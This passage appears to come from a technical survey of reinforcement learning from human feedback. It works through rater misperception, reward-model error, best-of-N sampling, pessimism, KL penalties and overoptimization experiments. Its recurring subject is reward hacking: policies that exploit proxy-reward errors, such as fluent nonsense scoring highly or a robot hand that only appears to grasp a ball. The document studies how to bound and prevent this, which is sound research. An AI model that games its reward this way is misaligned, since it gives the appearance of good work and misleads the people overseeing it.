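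This correction requires knowing what a rater believes about entire runs, which is unrealistic in complex environments. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an earlier experiment, raters watching a video rewarded a hand that was only in front of the ball. If the learner accounted for the raters' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute the reward to grasping.

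The return is identifiable in this approach if the raters' beliefs vary enough across observations. For instance, if raters always believe that a program is fast to the same degree that they believe it is correct, their feedback reveals only the combined value of speed and correctness. Separating the two requires showing raters some programs that they believe are correct but slow.

The learner can use a richer set of features in place of the raters' exact ones if that set can represent every return and pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if the beliefs expressed in it still vary enough. Lang and Forré suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

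Developers could also reduce the need to model raters' beliefs by paying for some evaluations in which raters see everything and combining these with cheaper partial ones. Or they could let raters question the AI system about what it did. Questioning works only if raters can extract the relevant information from the system in terms they understand, a problem that Lang and colleagues described in 2024 as unsolved.

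## From reward-model error to loss on the intended goal

Even if raters' choices determine the target exactly, a reward model fitted to a finite number of them will contain errors. A good score on new comparisons from the same source shows only that the average error is small, which is not enough for the basic regret bound to apply.

### A rare answer that the model overrates

Suppose that the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and that the learned reward is wrong about only one of them:

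| Kind of answer | Probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | 89.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fluent nonsense | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The model's average error is 0.0001, and it misorders only about 0.02% of random pairs. Yet a policy that maximizes the learned reward always answers with nonsense, so its regret is 0.9.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They show that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error some data distributions still allow high regret. The first result holds because, if the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on an answer with probability $D(y)$ in the data is at most $\varepsilon/D(y)$. If every answer has probability at least $d$, no error exceeds $\varepsilon/d$, and the regret is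 at most $2\varepsilon/d$. In the example, with each kind counted as one answer, $d$ is 0.0001, so an average error below 0.000005 would guarantee a regret of at most 0.1. The second result holds because, for any fixed $\varepsilon$, a bad answer can be so rare in the data that a large error on it hardly affects the average.

This guarantee is useless in practice for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token texts, so $d$ is at most $10^{-470}$. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from the reference policy.

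### How coverage limits the damage

A more useful guarantee compares the result with a particular good policy $\pi^*$ that the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where a smaller $C$ means better coverage. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, then $C = 100$. Let $\varepsilon^2$ now be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the answers of $\pi^*$ is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, so the learned reward can't underrate $\pi^*$ by more than this. It can still overrate other policies.

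Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing answers can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ relative to $\pi^*$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this limit is 0.125. They then ask how close best-of-$N$ sampling comes to it. This common method draws $N$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the example with fluent nonsense, it gives these results:

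| $N$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 |

Drawing more answers first makes it likelier that the sample includes a good one, and later makes it likelier that it includes nonsense. The general bound has a term for each effect. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, and for rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

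provided that $N$ is somewhat larger than $C$. The second term follows from the same inequality as before, because best-of-$N$ makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as the reference policy does. The best choice of $N$ gives a regret of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ can't improve on this dependence on $\varepsilon$ in general. With good coverage and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is roughly 0.01, while the limit for all methods is roughly 0.001. Best-of-$N$ does reach the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if $\pi^*$ makes no single answer much more likely than the reference policy does.

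The paper's own method reaches the limit without this condition by penalizing a policy's value of $C$, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken its guarantee. Setting the ideal weight on the penalty requires knowing both $C$ and $\varepsilon$. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of the penalized method stayed level.

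These conclusions depend on how one measures error and success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by the probability of beating a random answer from the reference policy, and the learned reward's error by how often it misorders two such answers, counting a mistaken tie as half. On these measures, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an $N$ still does harm. They remove that risk by choosing at random among the top $1/M$ of the sampled answers. In the example, with $M = 20$, only about 0.2% of the chosen answers are nonsense, however many answers the method samples.

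A high win rate doesn't guarantee a high average reward. If one answer in a thousand has a reward of 1 and all others have rewards below 0.001, a reward model that underrates the best answer misorders few pairs, but maximizing its score may lose almost all the available reward.

### Why the most likely reward can mislead

The size of the error depends on which answers raters compare as well as on how many comparisons they make. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the share of pairs that a fitted model orders correctly. The model gets a pair right whenever its error in the difference between the two rewards is smaller than the true difference. If $E$ is the mean squared error in these differences, then for every $k > 0$,

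$$\text{share ordered correctly} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\text{true difference}| \ge k\big) - \frac{E}{k^2}.$$

For example, if 90% of pairs differ by at least 0.5 and $E = 0.01$, the model orders at least 86% of all pairs correctly. The paper's bound on $E$ improves with more data but gets worse if few comparisons link one group of answers to another.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show how badly a weak link can affect the learned policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. In their example, the true weights on the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1:

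| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Raters compare actions 1 and 2 in all but one of $n$ comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the last. The first $n-1$ comparisons let us estimate the second weight, but only the last provides information about the first. The rater mistakenly picks action 2 in that comparison about 27% of the time. When this happens, the most likely first weight is usually positive, so maximizing the fitted reward leads to action 1 or 2, either of which is worse than action 4 by at least 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

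### Choosing by the worst plausible reward

The remedy is pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest value that the data leave plausible. It works as follows:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ that make the observed choices most likely.
2. Summarize the comparisons in a matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the features of the two answers compared. Directions in which the data vary little have small entries in $\Sigma$.
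3. Form the set of all weights $\theta$ with $\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)} \le f$, choosing $f$ so that the set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. Give each policy its lowest value over this set. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is its average feature vector and $v$ is a fixed reference vector, this lowest value is
$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi_\pi - v) - f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|.$$
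5. Choose the policy with the highest $\hat J$.

In the example, take $v$ to be the features of action 3. The width $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the penalty on action 4, because the data measure its only feature well. For actions 1 and 2, the other factor in the penalty grows like $\sqrt n$, which cancels the decrease in $f$. Further comparisons between these two actions therefore don't reduce the penalty on either one.

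The proof of the general guarantee splits the regret into three parts. Measure target value $J$ relative to $v$ as well, which doesn't affect differences between policies. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second bracket is at most 0 because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The third is at most 0 because a lowest plausible value can't exceed the true value if the set contains the true weights. Only the error on $\pi^*$ remains, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

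$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. The last factor measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The data needn't cover bad policies, because pessimism avoids policies whose value is uncertain. This form of the bound assumes that $\Sigma$ has an inverse; otherwise the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this dependence on $d$ and $n$ by more than a constant factor.

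The constant $\gamma$ can be tiny, because a comparison with an almost certain outcome gives little information about how much the rewards differ. If rewards can differ by 10, $\gamma$ is about $1/22{,}000$. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks if developers train more than the last layer. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as data accumulate, and developers have to approximate the pessimistic calculation.

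### When cheap feedback reduces the need for experts

Better coverage may require labels from people whose time is expensive. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, study a setting with a few comparisons from experts and many from cheaper raters whose preferences differ from the experts'. Cheap comparisons alone can't identify the expert policy, since even unlimited data would only reveal the cheaper raters' preferences. They can still reduce the number of expert comparisons needed under four conditions, which the paper illustrates with a student doctor and an experienced one:

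- The two doctors group patients alike. The student gives two patients the same distribution of advice exactly when the expert does.
- The student sometimes gives every distribution of advice that the expert uses, though perhaps to the wrong patients.
- A small number $D$ of coordinates is enough to describe these distributions.
- If the student treats two patients similarly, the expert doesn't treat them very differently.

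The expert's policy then differs from the student's only by a function on this $D$-dimensional space. Training first uses the student's data to learn to map prompts into the space and points in the space to answers. It then freezes both maps and uses the expert's data to learn the function between them, called an adapter.

In one example that meets the conditions, Zhu and colleagues divide the expert's log-probabilities by 5 to get the student's, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Where the expert favors one answer over another by 32 to 1, the student favors it by 2 to 1. The adapter only has to learn to make these preferences stronger. Crowd workers without medical training would probably fail the first condition, because they might miss the symptom that distinguishes two patients.

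With the adapter, the number of expert comparisons proven sufficient for an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly like $(1/\epsilon)^{D+2}$. Without it, $D$ is replaced by $D'$, the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts. Halving the error multiplies the number of comparisons by about 16 with the adapter if $D = 2$, and by about $5\times10^{30}$ without it if $D' = 100$. Both numbers of comparisons are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning from experts alone must take that many. The analysis also assumes that the first stage recovers its parts exactly, and the 2024 paper includes no experiments. The conditions are hard to check because they concern the expert policy that the developers are trying to learn.

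### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

All these guarantees concern the policy that a method finally selects. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, so the speed of improvement matters too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward fastest. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ per answer and chooses answers with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta_y)$. The gradient is then

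$$\frac{\partial \tilde J}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde J\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\nabla\tilde J\|^2 \le \sum_y \pi(y)\big(\tilde r(y)-\tilde J\big)^2.$$

The last sum is the variance of the proxy reward $\tilde r$ over the policy's own answers. If a reward model scores all the likely answers between 0.500 and 0.502, the variance is at most about $10^{-6}$, and training barely changes the policy even if the model ranks the answers perfectly. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help much if a few unlikely answers have very different scores and therefore determine the scale.

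Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. The result applies to both the proxy and the true reward, and it holds for general language models. For the one-number-per-answer policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one excellent answer and misorders nearly everything else. Best-of-$N$ doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

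Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, played the part of the true reward, so the researchers could measure the target exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures, with all rewards normalized to the same scale:

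| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, all from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

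Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures don't show that accuracy is generally harmful, because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance.

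The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the variance of the reward depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama language models, and none was best for all of them. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

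### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gradient formula to classify individual errors. An answer attracts probability if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average, and does so faster if it is already likely.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on policy gradient |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may settle on the bad answer |
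| A bad but likely answer gets a middling score | Harmful: progress may stall there |
| A wrong score is still below the initial average | Benign, unless the answer is one of the best |
| The answer is very unlikely at the start | Benign for a limited training time |
| A mediocre but likely answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy may find the best answer sooner |

As an example of a beneficial error, suppose that the best answer is worth 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has probability 0.2, and the rest are worth −1. The average reward is −0.62. The gradient is $0.01\times1.62 \approx 0.016$ for the best answer and $0.2\times1.42 \approx 0.28$ for the mediocre one, so the policy moves toward the mediocre answer first. Once it gives that answer almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes. If the proxy instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the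 best answer is above average, and the policy moves toward it directly.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best answer is rare enough at the start, but the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows much more slowly. If $p$ is the initial probability of the best answer, the proof bounds the times at order $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct reward and $p^{-1}$ with the altered one, so the ratio is only of order $p^{-1/13}$. The theorem also assumes that answers share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, moving toward it may help.

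The reward error on the fluent nonsense in the first example is harmful under exact optimization but can be harmless in a short training run. In the theorem for unlikely answers, the threshold below which an answer's initial probability is safe shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that does no damage in the first few passes can therefore still cause overoptimization later.

This classification suggests a different way to test reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every misordered comparison, while Shang and colleagues' harm-aware version leaves out those where the worse answers still score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was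 sometimes negative.

In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally likely at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases with a large initial gap where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

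## Penalizing departure from the reference model

Reward-model errors do the most damage on answers that the reference policy rarely gives, such as the fluent nonsense in the previous section. Developers therefore usually make the policy pay for moving away from the reference policy. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

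The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is measured in nats and is 0 when the two policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives one answer that has a probability of 1% under the reference policy, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations as of 2026 penalize this divergence.

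### The optimum in closed form

For each prompt $x$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta > 0$ is the price per nat. To solve this, define

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

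Taking logarithms gives $\tilde r = \beta\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is 0 only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. To get $\pi_\beta$, we multiply the reference probability of each answer by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

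In the previous section's example, the proxy is wrong only about nonsense, which makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers and scores 1 instead of 0. The optimum for that example behaves as follows:

| $\beta$ | Divergence (nats) | Share of nonsense | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.02% | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2% | 0.844 | 0.841 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.7% | 0.900 | 0.892 |
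| 0.01 | 8.7 | 96% | 0.996 | 0.039 |

Nonsense is 1,000 times rarer than good answers and scores 0.1 higher, so it overtakes them when $e^{0.1/\beta}$ exceeds 1,000, or when $\beta$ falls below about 0.0145. A moderate penalty works well here, but the proxy reward alone isn't enough to find that threshold. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy on high-quality answers matters after optimization, not its average error. The last row of the table fits this claim, since the only error is on the highest-scoring answer.

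The closed form also implies that the optimum's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between them, one in each direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) rewrites this gain as a covariance under the reference policy, so developers can estimate the whole trade-off between proxy reward and divergence from the reference policy's samples before training.

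### Overoptimization in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall of the target on language models of the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

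$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. For instance, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ peaks at 6.25 nats and loses its entire gain by 25 nats. Gao and his coauthors chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

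Gao and colleagues also found, however, that at a given divergence the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, whatever the penalty's weight. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much like early stopping. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ did, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

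Even with one method, how far a policy can safely diverge from the reference model varies between models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a language model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized at divergences where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not collapsed. These runs replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness but doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model.

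More recent experiments show the same rise and fall on newer models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with a cheap AI judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger AI judge graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. The table gives the stronger judge's scores at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

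| Policy | Medical: peak | Medical: later | Science: peak | Science: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. Randomly omitting some criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's later scores by up to 3 points on medicine and 7 on science, but they still fell from their peaks. The stronger judge is also only a proxy for the target, so a bias that changes with the policy could cause this fall, though a constant bias couldn't.

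In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number $M$ of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly like $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, but it predicted the larger proxies' results significantly less well. Collecting more comparisons is therefore an inefficient remedy, since going from 1,000 to a million raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 41%.

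### Errors with light tails

The KL penalty does come with a guarantee if extreme errors are rare enough. Write the proxy as the true reward plus an error $X$, and suppose that under the reference policy $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The closed form tells us how much a policy can gain from the error alone. Treat $X$ as if it were the reward. The best achievable value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is then $\beta\ln Z$, and for a Gaussian $\ln Z = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. So for every policy and every $\beta > 0$,

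$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \;\le\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ makes the right side as small as possible and gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The true gain is therefore at least the proxy gain minus $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a divergence of 2 nats, the error contributes at most 1, so a proxy gain of 2.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.5. This holds however the error depends on the true reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ upper bound on the gain in any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and notes that no algorithm can exceed it.

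Limited data add a second ceiling. Aouad and his coauthors model true rewards as independent Gaussians and prove that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. At most $2M$ answers appear in the comparisons, and the data can't distinguish the others from average ones. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow in step with $\ln(pM)$, and warn that going further risks overoptimization. Their theorem explains only why extra divergence stops helping. The proxy in their construction is the expected true reward given the data, and maximizing that can't lower the true reward on average.

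All these bounds use the divergence over whole answers, but training software may record an average per token instead. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal reasoning whose accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the recorded divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. An answer is either right or wrong, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, and if the recorded figures covered whole answers, the accuracy of the two checkpoints could differ by at most about 8 points. Part of the fall could be noise, since the test had only 84 questions. But if the recorded figures are per-token averages, a 300-token answer has a total divergence of about 2 nats, and the bound then allows any change in accuracy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) adds that developers estimate the divergence from samples and clip extreme values, which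 introduces further error.

If the error is also independent of the true reward, the penalized optimum's true reward never falls as $\beta$ decreases. When both are Gaussian, the gain in proxy reward splits between true reward and error in proportion to their variances. With standard deviations of 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the error, 80% of any proxy gain is a gain in true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the penalized optimum's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0.

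The downturn in the experiments must therefore come from heavy tails or from errors that depend on the true reward. The nonsense example is of the latter kind, since its only large error falls on the worst answers. It isn't enough for the errors to average 0 at every level of true reward. Suppose that the true reward is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and that the proxy is exact except on middling answers, with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky noise. Selecting only answers above a higher and higher proxy score leads to an average true reward of 1 and no more. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but even among middling answers a better one is likelier to pass a high threshold.)

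### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the KL penalty may offer no protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

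Their construction takes answers with proxy rewards above a threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. This adds about $c$ or more to the average proxy reward, however large $t$ is. If these answers originally had probability $q(t)$, the cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

With an exponential tail, $\ln(1/q(t))$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the penalty doesn't shrink to 0. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the penalty shrinks to 0.

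For example, suppose that $q(t) = t^{-2}$. Rewards above $10^6$ then have a probability of $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats from the reference policy. If the error were Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, the same divergence could add at most 0.017. The new policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times in 100,000, so its true reward hardly changes unless the rare answers have an extremely high or low true reward. Kwa and his coauthors call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning an enormous proxy reward with no real improvement.

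The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The number of texts of limited length is finite, so real rewards are always bounded, and the theorem is only a guide to what happens when some rewards are extremely large. Capping the reward removes the problem but may create another. For example, profits from trading stocks are heavy-tailed, so capping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

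To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and his coauthors examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat as well. Scores looked roughly Gaussian for the smaller model on random tokens and for the larger model on the written texts, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, very unlike the heavy-tailed case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to make the tails heavier artificially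 to test its methods.

Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, because no search can cover every text. If the errors are light-tailed, overoptimization in practice is more likely to come from dependence between the errors and the true reward. Kwa and his coauthors also think this, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference fine-tuning works as well as it does.

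### A bound from correlation

A different measure of departure gives a guarantee without any assumption about tails or independence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r > 0$ over what the reference policy does. They measure departure by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, here scaled to sum to 1:

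$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\eta^\pi(s,a)}{\eta^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\right] - 1.$$

For a single answer to a prompt, this is the coverage number $C$ from the previous section minus 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the results $z$ for the true reward and $\tilde z$ for the proxy. A policy's average of $z$ is then its true gain in standard deviations, and its average of $\tilde z$ is its proxy gain.
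2. Consider the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, $\tilde z - rz$. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r\cdot r = 1 - r^2$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy with divergence $\chi^2$ can raise the average of this part by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.

So the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

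$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With $r = 0.9$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least $(1-0.436)/0.9 \approx 0.63$ standard deviations. This is the highest lower bound for these values of $r$ and $\chi^2$, because the proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

In the nonsense example the correlation is 0.9965, so by that measure the proxy looks almost perfect. The bound still separates the good policy from the bad one:

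| Policy | KL | $\chi^2$ | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always good answers | 2.3 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| Always nonsense | 9.2 | 9,999 | 3.83 | −4.50 | −4.50 |

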